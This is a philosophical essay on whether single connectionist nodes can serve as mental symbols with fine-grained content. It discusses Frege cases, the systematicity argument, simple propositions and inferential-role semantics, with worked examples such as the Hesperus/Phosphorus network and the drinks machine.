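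The remaining way to distinguish symbols is by functional role, meaning how they cause one another and connect to perception and movement. Suppose one person passes from X IS A BACHELOR to X IS UNMARRIED and also to X IS NEUROTIC, while another makes only the first transition. If every transition counts, they don't have the same symbol BACHELOR. If only some count, a theorist has to say which ones, and there may not be enough that everyone shares. Even the step from being a star to being a celestial object is not universal, since some ancient Greeks apparently took the stars for holes in the celestial spheres. The step from being assassinated to being dead is more likely to be universal, but it does not single out one symbol, because a symbol for being executed leads to the same conclusion.

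This is awkward for Fodor in particular, because he had long argued against theories that identify content with inferential role, on the grounds that no two people would then have the same contents. Aydede objects that the same argument applies to identifying symbols by functional role. He adds that Fodor's pair of a denotation and a symbol is close to what two-factor theorists call content, which is a referent together with an internal role. To that extent, whether HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS differ in content or only as vehicles depends on how one uses the word "content".

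Fodor gives one of several replies in *The Elm and the Expert*, where he treats Frege cases as exceptions to psychological laws, which he states in terms of reference. Oedipus wants to avoid marrying his mother but marries her because he does not know that Jocasta is his mother. The law that people try to bring about what they want holds only when other things are equal, and here they are not. On this view, psychology does not need shared symbols, but, as Fodor acknowledged to Aydede, it can no longer explain such behaviour by the content of the thoughts behind it.

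Rey doubts that these cases are exceptional. Science and mathematics are full of equations that people had to work hard to discover, and even balancing a chequebook can produce a surprise. Knowing an identity does not always remove the difference, either. Someone can notice that a triangle has equal sides without noticing that it has equal angles, even though she knows that the two go together. This seems a strong objection, because if people so often think of one thing in several ways, psychologists can't set this aside as they would a rare malfunction.

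Schneider (2009), in *Lot, CTM, and the elephant in the room*, argues that the language of thought programme has never had a plausible conception of a mental symbol. She proposes identifying a symbol by its total computational role and accepting that different people will rarely share one. *On Individuating LOT Symbols* reports part of her reply to the objection that symbols could not then be shared, which is that cognitive science also has laws that apply to what thoughts refer to rather than to symbols. She can therefore use symbols to explain Frege cases within one person and reference to compare people.

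Rey raises two problems for this. The first is that a symbol's total role changes whenever its owner learns something, yet Oedipus has to keep the same symbol for Jocasta throughout his confusion. Fodor's appeal to physical realisation may help with this, since it only has to work within one brain. The second, harder problem is that symbols for ghosts and for souls arguably refer to nothing, so reference cannot distinguish them, but people who fear ghosts have something in common that people who believe in souls may lack.

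Total role would also be a very strict test of whether nodes are of the same type. If a modeller adds one word to the reading model, every existing word node gains an inhibitory neighbour, so by this test none of them is of the same type as before. It would be more natural to say that the node for WORK is still the same representation, with one more competitor.

Rey instead uses only a small part of the role where possible. A bishop in chess is a piece with certain legal moves, whatever strategy a player has for it, and a symbol for "and" might similarly be one that obeys the rules for introducing and eliminating "and". Names and most predicates have no such short list of rules. Rey also thinks a full theory of symbols would be premature. The arguments for a language of thought support the claim that some such language exists, but nobody yet knows enough about what it must express, or how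 neurons encode it, to specify its symbols. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis as a research programme, but it leaves the explanation of Frege cases incomplete, because that explanation depends directly on which symbols are the same.

### The hypothesis now

Recent defenders rely less than Fodor did on a comparison with computer programs. They characterize a language-like format by properties that tend to occur together: discrete constituents, constituents that keep their identity in different roles, predicates with arguments, logical operators, use in many kinds of inference, and abstract content. They find signs of this format in object perception, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in the automatic thinking of adults. This evidence supports the view that the mind also uses structured representations outside deliberate reasoning. It bears less directly on the difference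 between HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS, because distinguishing them requires two discrete symbols but not logical operators or predicates.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, separates the claim that some cognitive states represent in a language-like way from the further claim that the brain processes them as a digital computer would. He argues that evidence about neural hardware rules out the Classical version of the language of thought, which he attributes to Fodor among others and which relies on digital symbols and computations. He thinks the evidence supports a Nonclassical version, in which some neural representations mirror some of the structure of natural language but encode information nondigitally. In this version, the neural processes that use these representations respond to many features besides syntax. He does not offer a detailed model of how this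 works.

If Piccinini is right, Fodor's treatment of Frege cases needs some adjustment. In a digital system, each token belongs to one of a fixed set of types, so two tokens are clearly either the same symbol or different ones. Neural signals that vary continuously don't divide into types by themselves. They could still form types if later processes responded one way to one range of signals and another way to a different range, but then symbols would again be distinguished partly by what they do.

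Piccinini also concludes that the best-supported version of the language of thought hypothesis is fairly narrow, and close to the view that people have inner episodes that feel like speech. This version makes the Paderewski case harder to explain. If Peter thinks in internal English, he has one inner word, "Paderewski", for both the pianist and the statesman. To distinguish his two beliefs, a defender would have to separate two uses of this word by something other than its form, such as the memories connected with each use.

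## Whether a single node can represent a whole proposition

Two nodes can do the work of two mental symbols for Venus only if a single node can represent something like the proposition that Venus is bright. There is a short argument that no node can. This version is a reconstruction and does not follow any one author's wording:

1. Fine-grained propositions have structure.
2. Only a vehicle with matching structure can represent a structured proposition.
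3. A node has no structure of that kind.
4. So no node can represent a fine-grained proposition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that nodes have fine-grained propositional content has to reject at least one of them.

### A node and its label

It is hard to deny that nodes lack structure, although network diagrams can obscure this. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a network of three nodes labeled "A&B", "A" and "B". The label "A&B" contains "A", and its meaning depends on what "A" means. But the node it labels has, in their words, "no semantically interpreted parts".

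A node that represents a whole proposition may have parts that are not constituents. If a node in a model corresponds to a hundred neurons in a brain, it has at least a hundred parts. But Fodor and Pylyshyn count parts as constituents only if they have contents of their own, and a single neuron in such a group need not represent anything.

A node's activity does not work like a predicate. If the node for WORK stood for the word and its being active stood for the word's being present, an active node would have something like a subject and a predicate, but every active node in the network would have the same predicate. In a language, "is present" contrasts with "is missing" and "is misspelt", and activity has no such alternatives. The difference between an active and an inactive node is more like the difference between having a sentence in one's belief box and not having it there.

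### Unstructured vehicles for structured contents

The premise that only structured vehicles can represent structured propositions is much weaker. A ship can raise a single flag, divided diagonally into red and yellow, to signal that there is a man overboard. That is a whole proposition, but neither half of the flag means anything by itself. Fodor accepted that mental states could also represent whole propositions without having meaningful parts. He based his case for structured symbols on how people think, not on limits to what a simple symbol could mean.

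A defender of the premise could reply that sailors understand the flag because a signal book explains it in a structured sentence. The weaker premise would then be that an unstructured vehicle can represent a structured proposition only if it gets its content from a structured vehicle somewhere else. An ultralocal network doesn't meet this condition because it has no signal book or sentences from which its nodes could get their content.

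This argument would be convincing if every content came from a convention or a translation, but causal theories of content imply otherwise. If a node represents whatever normally activates it, it can represent that a man is overboard without anyone having written the sentence down. But such dependence on the world, as in Stalnaker's account, can't determine which structured proposition the node represents when several are true in exactly the same cases. In a language of thought, the parts of the symbol would help determine this.

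So the premise is false as it stands, but anyone who assigns a structured proposition to a node still has to explain which facts give the node's content its parts and their arrangement.

### Simple propositions

According to Lormand's summary of "Connectionist Content", representations with no syntactic or semantic structure can realise genuine propositional attitudes and can therefore take part in genuine inference. He calls the content of a node of this kind a simple proposition. Since neither the node nor its content has structure, this amounts to rejecting the claim that fine-grained propositions must have structure.

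The definition of fine-grained content is compatible with a single node representing a whole proposition, because things can differ without having different parts. Two points on a line, for example, have no parts but differ in position, that is, in their relations to other points. If simple propositions are like this, their relations to other contents might distinguish them from each other.

One reason to call such a content a proposition, rather than an idea or a concept, is that it can be true or false. Someone who shouts "Fire!" can be right or wrong, although the shout has no separate subject and predicate. The node for WORK is similar. If the display is a smudged WORD and the network settles on WORK, the network has made a mistake. This would not be a mistake if the node merely stood for the word WORK, as a name does.

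It is less clear that the node's activity is a propositional attitude. Lormand describes a mental symbol as the physical embodiment of an idea, and an idea as something that can figure in many attitudes to the same proposition. For example, a person can believe, doubt or hope that the word on the page is WORK. In the reading model, the node serves only as a stronger or weaker hypothesis about the display. This limitation may not matter much for early perception, where hope plays little role, but it makes the node a marginal case of a mental symbol by Lormand's own description.

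Simple propositions are also awkward to state, because any English sentence a modeller uses to label a node has structure. "The word WORK is present" has separate expressions for the word and for presence, but the model has no general representation of either words or presence. If the node's content is simple, the sentence describes it only roughly. That is tolerable as long as nobody draws conclusions from the label's wording, but the difference between "the word WORK is present" and "the letters W, O, R and K are present in that order" is partly a difference in wording. We could tell structured propositions apart by noting that the letters are parts of only one of them, but simple propositions have no parts, so something outside the content has to show that there are two.

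Another problem arises if people's beliefs do have structured contents. The content of the WORK node is then not quite what a reader comes to believe when she reads the word, and some process has to convert the simple content into the structured one. This is not a strong objection, since perception presumably involves such conversions anyway, but it means that a node and a belief with the same label might not have the same content.

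### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn have a different complaint about nodes. They describe one node in their network as having the content A&B, and they do not argue that it couldn't have this content. They object that the nodes for A&B, A and B are related only causally. Activity in the A&B node causes activity in the A node, which is how the network infers A from A&B.

For comparison, they describe a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. Ten simple sentences can form 45 conjunctions of two different sentences, ignoring order. The network needs 45 nodes for these conjunctions and 90 links from them to their conjuncts, while the tape machine needs two rules, one for each half of a conjunction.

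The main problem is that a network could have the A&B node without the A node or the B node. It could then represent that A and B but not that A. Lormand gives several examples to show that people aren't like this. We never find someone who can infer P&Q from P&Q&R but can't infer P from P&Q. Nor do we find anyone who can think of a cup of black coffee but not of a black cup of coffee. Sometimes the dependence holds between groups of thoughts. Anyone who can think that sugar is white and that coffee is brown can also think that coffee is white and that sugar is brown.

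Lormand calls these facts intuitively obvious but fully empirical. Structured symbols explain them fairly well. The thoughts that Mary loves John and that John loves Mary have parts of the same types, so a person who has the parts for one can also think the other, provided the mind lets the parts combine in either order, as English grammar does. Processes can also use the common parts. In a production system, a program made of if-then rules, a rule such as "if x is white, then x is not yellow" applies to toothpaste, teeth and anything else the system has a symbol for.

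The reading model is partly systematic. It has a node for each of 26 letters in each of four positions, 104 nodes in all, so it can represent a final T if it can represent an initial T. But this is only because McClelland and Rumelhart included all 104 nodes. The network could have operated with one missing. At the level of words, the model is hardly systematic. It has nodes for only 1,179 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. It has a node for WORK but none for WROK, whereas a person who can think that WORK is on the page can also think that WROK is.

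### Is it a thought if it has no relatives?

Some philosophers hold that systematicity needs no psychological explanation because it is part of what we mean by "thought". Lormand cites Gareth Evans for this view. Under Evans's generality constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a concept of, and that *b* is F, for every other thing *b* she can think about. On this view, we should not say that someone thinks that Mary loves John if she cannot think that John loves Mary.

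A defender of ultralocal networks might welcome this, because if we don't ascribe the content "Mary loves John" to a node with no systematic relatives, unsystematic thoughts are impossible by definition. Fodor conceded that his argument assumes that systematicity is at least sometimes a contingent fact, and that if it never were, nobody would need a language of thought to explain it.

Lormand thinks Fodor conceded too much. He uses the term "pseudothought" for something that is exactly like a thought except that the person can't also have the related thoughts that a thought requires. A pseudothought that Mary loves John would be a thought that Mary loves John if the person could also think that John loves Mary, and so on. If thoughts do have this requirement, we must explain why people regularly have thoughts and never have mere pseudothoughts. An ultralocal network still doesn't explain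 this, since its nodes could just as easily have been pseudothoughts.

This answer seems right. Suppose a shop decides to call a box of pieces a chess set only if it contains all 32. That decision doesn't explain why every box in the storeroom contains 32. Lormand mentions that one could escape by denying that having a thought consists in having an internal representation, and treating talk of thoughts as a way of describing or predicting behaviour. He sets this aside because most cognitive scientists, including connectionists, believe in internal representations.

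The generality constraint threatens simple propositions more than the systematicity argument does because, unlike that argument, it bears on what a node can represent. If it applies to every state with propositional content, then the node for WORK lacks such content until the network can represent enough related propositions. But Evans meant it as a condition on thoughts, and he allowed that perceptual states could carry information without meeting it. It would also be strange if failing the constraint mattered to the psychology of reading. A pseudothought that WORK is present would respond to the same displays and excite the same letters as the corresponding thought, so it would explain just as much about how people recognise letters.

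### The four-thought insect

Evolution might explain systematicity without any help from structure. Lormand attributes this reply to David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick, and to Kim Sterelny, and discusses it with an imaginary insect that can "think" only four things:

- that warm food is near;
- that cold food is near;
- that warm water is near;
- that cold water is near.

Each thought is a single node. The four thoughts are systematically related, since they combine two temperatures with two substances, but nothing about the network explains why every insect has all four nodes rather than just three. Biology may still explain this. If each node helps insects survive, natural selection could preserve all four, and what they represent could be innate.

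Lormand accepts this for the insect but denies that it works for people. People have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, and presumably not all of the capacities for them are innate. Someone who can think about 100 people can think 9,900 thoughts of the form "x loves y", not counting self-love. If she meets one more person, she can immediately think 200 new ones, 100 in which the new person loves someone and 100 in which someone loves the new person. Natural selection can't have prepared a node for each of these thoughts, because her ancestors never met this person, and she doesn't have to learn each thought separately.

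Evolution could have produced systematic thought indirectly, by producing a kind of mind that guarantees it. Lormand does not dispute this, but we still need to know what kind of mind would guarantee it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer is a mind with a language of thought.

The insect's four nodes seem to be good representations, although none of them has parts and only natural selection keeps them together. The reading model's 104 letter nodes are more like these than like nodes for thoughts about love, because an alphabet is small and stays the same when a reader meets someone new.

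### Martin Davies's drinks machine

In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Martin Davies argues for something close to the view that systematicity requires structured symbols wherever it is no accident. He draws on our ordinary ideas of thoughts, concepts and inference to support a language of thought, and finds an apparent conflict between those ideas and connectionism. Lormand adapts Davies's example of a machine that serves coffee or tea, with or without milk. A customer inserts one of four kinds of token, and each kind produces a different drink. We can treat an inserted token as the machine's "thought" about what the customer wants.

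The machine could have four independent mechanisms, each recognising one kind of token and delivering one drink. These thoughts would not be systematically related. If the mechanism for B-tokens were missing, the other three kinds of token would still work.

Now suppose instead that it is no accident that a machine that can process A-tokens and D-tokens can also process B-tokens and C-tokens. Davies argues that it must then have mechanisms that several kinds of token share:

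- M1 delivers coffee, given an A-token or a B-token.
- M2 delivers tea, given a C-token or a D-token.
- M3 adds milk, given an A-token or a C-token.
- M4 withholds milk, given a B-token or a D-token.

Processing an A-token requires M1 and M3, and processing a D-token requires M2 and M4. A machine that can process both therefore has all four mechanisms, which is everything it needs to process B-tokens and C-tokens. But M1 can respond to both A-tokens and B-tokens only if they share a property that C-tokens and D-tokens lack, and the same goes for the other mechanisms. The properties could be shape and colour, as in this table.

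| Token | Drink | Shape | Colour | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coffee with milk | round | red | M1 and M3 |
| B | coffee without milk | round | blue | M1 and M4 |
| C | tea with milk | square | red | M2 and M3 |
| D | tea without milk | square | blue | M2 and M4 |

Davies concludes that inserting a token is a syntactically complex state. The token's shape represents whether the customer wants coffee or tea, and its colour represents whether they want milk. Like the words in a sentence, each property has its own content and effects, and the content of the whole depends on both.

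Lormand agrees with the account of how the machine works but finds no syntax in it, because his definition of syntax requires literal parts. A token's roundness and redness are both located where the whole token is, not in separate parts of it. He therefore takes the machine to show that a system can be systematic without a language of thought, which is the opposite of Davies's conclusion.

Lormand has a good reason for insisting on literal parts. If every non-accidental case of systematicity counts as a case of syntax, the language of thought hypothesis comes close to restating systematicity instead of explaining it. But his definition makes syntax depend heavily on how a token carries its information. Suppose the manufacturer replaced shape and colour with two stickers on each token, one on the left half for coffee or tea and one on the right half for milk. Mechanisms of the same four kinds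 would read the stickers, yet by Lormand's definition the machine would have acquired syntax. On Aydede's definition, which doesn't require literal parts, Davies could already count the original tokens as structured. For this machine, the dispute seems to be largely about which definition is more useful.

The definition matters more when we ask how many thoughts a system could have. States of one object can combine only if they are compatible. A token can't be both round and square, so it can't represent a demand for coffee and tea together. A connectionist node is even more limited, because at a given moment it typically has just two independent states that affect the network, its activation level and its threshold. A single node could therefore replace all four tokens, with high or low activation representing coffee or tea and a high or low threshold representing whether milk is wanted.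 But Lormand points out that it could never combine more than two ideas, while people easily understand sentences of twenty words or more. A node also can't repeat an idea within a single moment. The idea of loving occurs twice in "John loves Mary more than Sally loves Harry", but an object can't be in the same state twice at the same time. If the node represents the ideas one after another, the sequence has parts in time and so counts as syntax.

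Lormand argues that the combined states of several nodes have spatial parts, even if we treat the nodes as a single object. A pair of nodes has four states, two activation levels and two thresholds, and all of them might seem to be located where the pair is. A large enough group would then have as many states as anyone could want, with no spatial parts among them. But we locate states, Lormand argues, to keep track of what can affect what. A signal takes time to travel from one node to the other, and we can't explain the delay if we say that both nodes' states are in the same place. Each node's activation is therefore located at that node.

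Some systems could lack this limitation. Wayne Davis suggested to Lormand a mind that works like a loudspeaker. The sound of an oboe represents John, a trumpet represents Mary and a drum represents loving, and the oboe plays middle C when John is the one who loves. All the sounds occupy the same region, but many can combine at once. Lormand does not think this helps connectionists, because their momentary representations are patterns of activation across nodes in different places. The example does show that the language of thought hypothesis could be false of the brain even if thought is systematic.

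### A limit on the range of thoughts

The systematicity argument is a strong objection to ultralocal networks as a theory of the whole mind, but it does not show that a single node can't represent a proposition. In fact, the argument assumes that one can. If the A&B node did not represent that A and B, a network with only that node would not be an example of what Fodor and Pylyshyn object to, which is representing A&B without being able to represent A. A mind that could think that Mary loves John and nothing else about love would be very limited in how many thoughts it could have, but it could still have that one.

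However, the content of one node may depend partly on other nodes. Suppose we remove the nodes for A and B from the three-node network and keep the node for A&B. If this node gets its content from what activates it, it may still represent A&B. But if it represents A&B because it activates the nodes for A and B, then removing them changes what it represents, and no such network could represent the conjunction without also representing its parts.

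## Whether a node's connections can give it fine-grained content

Suppose the A&B node gets its content from its links to the nodes for A and B. It becomes active only when both are active, and it then helps keep each active. A node for "A or B" would be activated by either A or B alone and would activate neither. If the nodes for A and B already have contents, such links seem enough to distinguish a conjunction from a disjunction. Inferential-role theories extend this idea to content in general.

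### Content as inferential role

On an inferential-role theory, a thought gets its content from the inferences that lead to it and from it. For example, to have the concept of a vixen is to be prepared to move from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen", and from there to "x is a mammal" (*Conceptual Role Semantics*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, represents a sentence's role as a pair of sets, the set of inferences to it and the set of inferences from it. He then has to construct the roles of words from the roles of the sentences that contain them. This step isn't needed for a node whose content is a simple proposition, because the node's role is just its incoming and outgoing connections, with their weights.

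One argument for such theories is that having a concept of something takes more than responding to it. A thermostat responds to temperature without understanding anything. Someone who can pick out red things does not have the concept of red unless she also knows, for instance, that red things are coloured and that they are not blue. The reading model meets a modest version of this requirement because its word nodes inhibit one another, so that activity in the node for WORK counts against WORD.

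Frege cases provide another argument. An inferential-role theorist can say that "table salt" and "sodium chloride" differ in content for someone who makes different inferences with them.

Short-armed versions of conceptual role semantics count only transitions from one representation to another. They are unpromising for nodes, because swapping K and R in all the labels of the reading model leaves the links between letters and words unchanged. Long-armed versions, such as Gilbert Harman's, also count the perceptions that lead to a thought and the actions that result from it. *Holism* (Block 1998) describes a two-factor theory, on which content consists of a reference and an internal role. Reference matters most for translation and communication, and internal role for explaining what people do.

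Even a long-armed role may contain too little to settle a node's content. The node for WORK receives excitation from four letter nodes, sends excitation back to them, and exchanges inhibition with 1,178 other word nodes. These connections fit "the word WORK is present" and "the letters W, O, R and K are present in that order" equally well. The inhibition fits both because two strings of letters can't occupy the same place, and neither can two words. If a modeller added a link from this node to one that represents that the text is about labour, the role would fit the first content better, because a string of letters alone gives no reason to expect any topic. Connections could therefore distinguish the two contents, but the reading model lacks the connections needed.

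### Two nodes for Venus

To see what role might add to reference, consider again the network in which evening sightings of Venus activate node A and sightings at dawn activate node B. Assume that both nodes represent that Venus is bright. (If A instead represents that Venus is bright in the evening, the two contents already differ as sets of possible situations, so the example depends on what fixes reference.) Each node sends activation to three further nodes:

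- P, which represents that the bright body has phases like the moon's;
- H, which represents that the bright body is hot;
- N, which represents that night is coming.

The weights from A to P, H and N are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, and those from B are 0.1, 0.9 and 0. A sighting gives A or B an activation of 0.9, and P, H and N each become active when their net input reaches 0.5.

In the evening, P receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, H receives 0.09 and N receives 0.63, so P and N become active. At dawn, only H becomes active. The network is rather like someone who has learned different things about Hesperus and Phosphorus and doesn't know that they are the same planet.

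A link of weight 0.9 in each direction between A and B now represents learning that they are, and neither node's activation can exceed 1. An evening sighting first raises A to 0.9, and A then raises B to 0.81. Feedback from B raises A to its maximum, and B settles at 0.9. The table gives the activations of A and B and the net inputs to the other three nodes.

| Sighting | Link between A and B | A | B | Input to P | Input to H | Input to N |
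|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | none | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Dawn | none | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Evening | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Dawn | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

With the link, all three nodes become active at both times of day. This is the right result for phases and heat, since whatever is true of Hesperus is true of Phosphorus. But the network now also represents at dawn that night is coming, because node A was a good sign of nightfall only when it was never active at dawn. A person who learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus would also have to stop treating Hesperus as a sign of nightfall. To correct the network, a modeller could lower the weight from A to N and give N an input from a node that responds to fading light.

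It is also unclear how the network could acquire the link by itself. Hebb's rule won't create it from sightings, because no sighting is both in the evening and at dawn, so A and B are never active together before the link exists. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the rule even weakens connections between nodes that are not active together. The information that there is only one planet has to come from elsewhere, and in this example the modeller supplies it.

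### Whether the link changes the contents

If content is just reference, A and B had the same content. If content is role, their contents differed from the start, since A led to the conclusion about phases and B to the one about heat. On a two-factor theory, they had the same reference but different roles. This theory seems to best describe someone who thinks of Venus in two ways, but that does not by itself refute Fodor's view, on which A and B would be two types of vehicle with a single content.

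One reason to count role as part of content is that different vehicles could have the same role. Two people can have the same thought although their brains differ, and a node in one network might have the same role as a pattern of activation in another. If so, role could explain what these thinkers have in common, which a difference between vehicles inside one head cannot do. This argument depends on whether roles can be the same in different systems.

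The link changed the roles of A and B. To measure the change, we can add each node's direct effects on P, H and N to its effects through the other node, per unit of activation and ignoring further loops. Before the link, A's effects were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 and B's were 0.1, 0.9 and 0, so the differences added up to 2.2. With the link, A's effects are 0.89, 0.91 and 0.70 and B's are 0.82, 0.99 and 0.63, so the differences add up to 0.22. The roles still differ, but by a tenth as much as before.

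If content is total role, the contents of both nodes have changed. This is an odd account of learning. Someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus seems to keep both her old thoughts and discover that they are about one planet. If the discovery replaces both contents, what she now knows is not about the contents that puzzled her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) raises a similar problem about drawing any new conclusion. If accepting the conclusion changes what its terms mean, they no longer mean what they did in the premises, and the inference is invalid.

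Block reports an argument by Hilary Putnam and himself that ordinary learning does change internal content. Twins grow up in different communities, and the word "grug" means beer in one and whisky in the other. At ten, nothing in either twin's head reflects the difference, so the internal part of what they mean is the same. By twelve, one knows that grug is beer and the other that it is whisky, and the internal part now differs. The twins have only acquired ordinary information, so such information must be able to change internal content.

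The example may be too favourable to this conclusion. Which drink a word names is unusually important to its meaning, but it is less plausible that a twin's concept changes when she hears that the local shop has run out of grug. The link between A and B seems more like the first case, since it affects everything the network does after a sighting. Even so, a two-factor theorist can say that the link changed only the roles of A and B, and that both still represent that Venus is bright.

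### Inference and association

A theory of *inferential* role applies to nodes only if the transitions between them are inferences. Thinking of salt often makes people think of pepper, but they don't infer one from the other. If the link from A to P is also just an association, it is a questionable basis for content.

Lormand holds that nodes can take part in genuine inference because they can have propositional content. The network can still be associationist, since inference on this view depends on what the nodes represent, not on how one leads to another. But an inferential-role theorist who accepted his reason would risk arguing in a circle. If a transition is an inference because the states have propositional content, they can't have that content merely because of the inference. Lormand treats inferential role as only one component of content, so he could avoid the circle by starting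 from other components.

Another way out of the circle is to define inferential roles causally. Many inferential-role theorists define a role by the transitions a person regularly makes or is disposed to make, and a weight in a network is a disposition of this kind. But this definition may count too many transitions as part of a role. Block excludes some effects, such as a depressing thought lowering someone's immunity. The association between salt and pepper is harder to exclude, because a link between their nodes is physically no different from the link between the nodes for A&B and A.

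Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a computational step faithful to content if, roughly, its output is guaranteed or likely to be true when its input is. The step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents involved. For example, a network trained to label photographs outputs "train" for inputs of one kind, and this works because those inputs tend to be pictures of trains. Inferring that Abe flies from the premises that all sparrows fly and that Abe is a sparrow is not content-specific, because the same procedure works for any individual and any two properties.

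Shea's claim about neural networks concerns distributed patterns, but in an ultralocal network, where each representation is a single node, the steps between nodes seem content-specific too. Shea points out that single units all follow common principles in summing and passing on activation. However, the step from A to P is reliable because Venus has phases, and the same summation with another weight or another label would give a wrong result.

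The step from A&B to A is logically valid, but the network does not make it by a procedure that would work for other conjunctions. So a transition can be both an inference in Lormand's sense and content-specific in Shea's.

The same approach clarifies the case of salt and pepper. If two nodes represent that salt is on the table and that pepper is on the table, the step between them is a reasonable guess, since the two are often set out together. If the nodes represent only salt and pepper, the step is mere association, because neither content can be true or false. In this case, as Lormand holds, whether the step is more than association depends on whether the states have propositional content.

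We can't use Shea's test to decide which links give a node its content, because we need to know the contents before we can ask whether a step is faithful to them. A two-factor theorist could use the test at a second stage. Reference would determine when a node's activity is true, and only faithful links would then count towards the node's role. That would exclude accidental links, but it would also exclude a thinker's regular mistakes, which psychologists need in order to explain what people do. In the Venus network, the link from A to N would count towards A's role only until the modeller connected A and B.

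### If every connection counts

The best-known objection to inferential-role theories is that they lead to holism, on which the content of each representation depends on all the others. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore have pressed it in several works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument that leads to holism as follows:

1. Some of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning.
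2. If some of them are part of its meaning, they all are.
3. So all of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning.

Atomists, including Fodor and Lepore, reject the first premise. Molecularists reject the second and say that meaning depends on a small number of special inferences. Many philosophers follow Quine in doubting that there is a principled way to pick out these inferences, and anyone who identifies mental symbols by part of their functional role faces the same difficulty. Picking out the special connections in a network looks even harder, because connections differ only in where they go, their sign and their strength.

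Block illustrates the consequences with two people, only one of whom infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake". If every inference affects meaning, they mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". They therefore can't disagree about whether rattling snakes are dangerous, since the sentence one accepts has a different meaning from the sentence the other rejects. Nor could either of them change her mind about it. Two people would also very rarely have the same belief, so there could hardly be a law about what people do when they believe they are in danger.

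The problem is easy to see in a network trained by backpropagation, which can adjust every weight after every example. A network that learns from 10,000 photographs might go through 10,000 different sets of contents. Two networks that start with different random weights would almost certainly never have the same set of contents, even if they eventually gave the same answer for every photograph.

Fodor and Lepore also object that inferential roles are not compositional. People infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, but this doesn't follow from what they infer from "pet" and "fish" separately. Block replies that it does follow if the role of "pet" includes the inference to "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish". He adds that anyone who excludes this inference is assuming that holism is false. Either way, the objection doesn't affect a single node, because a node has no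 parts from which its content could derive.

The second premise of the argument for holism is weak. Block compares the argument to claiming that everyone is bald because there is no principled line between a bald man's number of hairs and other people's. Even if there is no sharp boundary, it doesn't follow that every connection counts. But he adds that a molecularist still has to say how to choose the connections that count.

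Another gap, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that a change in the facts that determine meanings need not change any meaning, even if those facts are all interconnected. Several sets of facts might determine the same meaning. The Venus network without the link is an example, if we define A's role as the set of nodes it can activate after a sighting. The weight from A to P could fall from 0.8 to 0.56 and P would still become active, because 0.9 × 0.56 is just over 0.5. If the link between A and B had a weight of only 0.1, H would receive about 0.17 in the evening and stay inactive. Small changes in weight would then leave every role unchanged.

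At least for networks with thresholds, this answers the claim that every change of weight changes every content. When activation varies smoothly, the network has no built-in cut-off, and a theorist who adds one has to justify it. A cut-off doesn't prevent a strong new link from changing a role in either kind of network.

### Similar roles and shared reference

Harman and Block argue that people can agree or communicate without having exactly the same contents, because contents can be more or less similar. Block compares this to degrees of belief. Someone can be 90 per cent confident of each of ten independent claims but only about 35 per cent confident that all ten are true. If we can say only that she believes or disbelieves each claim, she seems to contradict herself, but the problem disappears once we allow degrees. Block concedes, however, that no one has made specific suggestions about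 the dimensions of similarity.

Counting the connections that two nodes share is not an adequate way to compare their contents, as the reading model shows. Each word node can receive input from 104 letter nodes and from every other word node. Of the 1,283 nodes that could affect the node for WORK or the node for WORD, 1,279 have the same kind of connection to both. The exceptions are the final K, the final D and the two word nodes themselves. By this measure the contents of the two word nodes are almost identical, even though each node inhibits the other. If we count only excitatory connections from letters, they still share three out of four. A useful measure would have to give the final letter much more importance, and a bare list of connections provides no basis for doing so.

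David Lewis's suggestion that a state need only fit most of a role has the same weakness. If three inferences are closely tied to the meaning of "if", on his approach any relation that satisfies two of them is good enough. Block notes that this makes it more likely that several things will fit one definition, and the nodes for WORD and WORK would both fit most definitions of either role.

Comparing nodes in different networks is even harder. To say that two nodes have similar roles, we need to know which of their connections correspond. This was easy in the Venus example because A and B led to the same three nodes. In another network, we would first have to find a node with the same content as P. For this reason, Fodor and Lepore object that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning.

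Reference can provide the common points. If we already know that a node in the second network represents that Venus has phases, we can match it to P without comparing roles, and then ask how similar the roles of the nodes that lead to each are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two replies as complementary, and Block himself combines them. For nodes, this combination seems better than either reply alone, provided that something other than role fixes reference. We could also compare whole activation spaces, which is more natural for distributed representations.

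Fodor and Lepore ask what holds the two factors together, and why something could not have the role of "water" but refer to the number four. Role and reference are easy to separate in a node. A modeller could change the inputs to A so that it responded to Jupiter, and leave its outgoing weights alone. Jupiter's appearance would then trigger inferences suited to Venus.

On Block's account, the internal factor is neither true nor false, which is more awkward for Lormand. A simple proposition must be true or false, so a node's role can't be a simple proposition by itself. A two-factor theorist would have to say that the node's truth or falsity comes from its reference and that its role adds only the finer distinctions.

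Block's reply about psychological laws is easier to apply to networks. A law can cover all contents without naming any of them. For example, whatever someone's goal is, if she believes that an action is required to reach it, she will try to perform that action. Block compares holistic states to the total states of a computer, which rarely recur but still change according to general laws. In the reading model, the rule for updating activations also applies to every node, whatever it represents. Such a rule is enough to explain how one network works, but a psychologist who wants to say that most readers recognise WORK in the same way still needs something those readers have in common.

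### Many meanings at once

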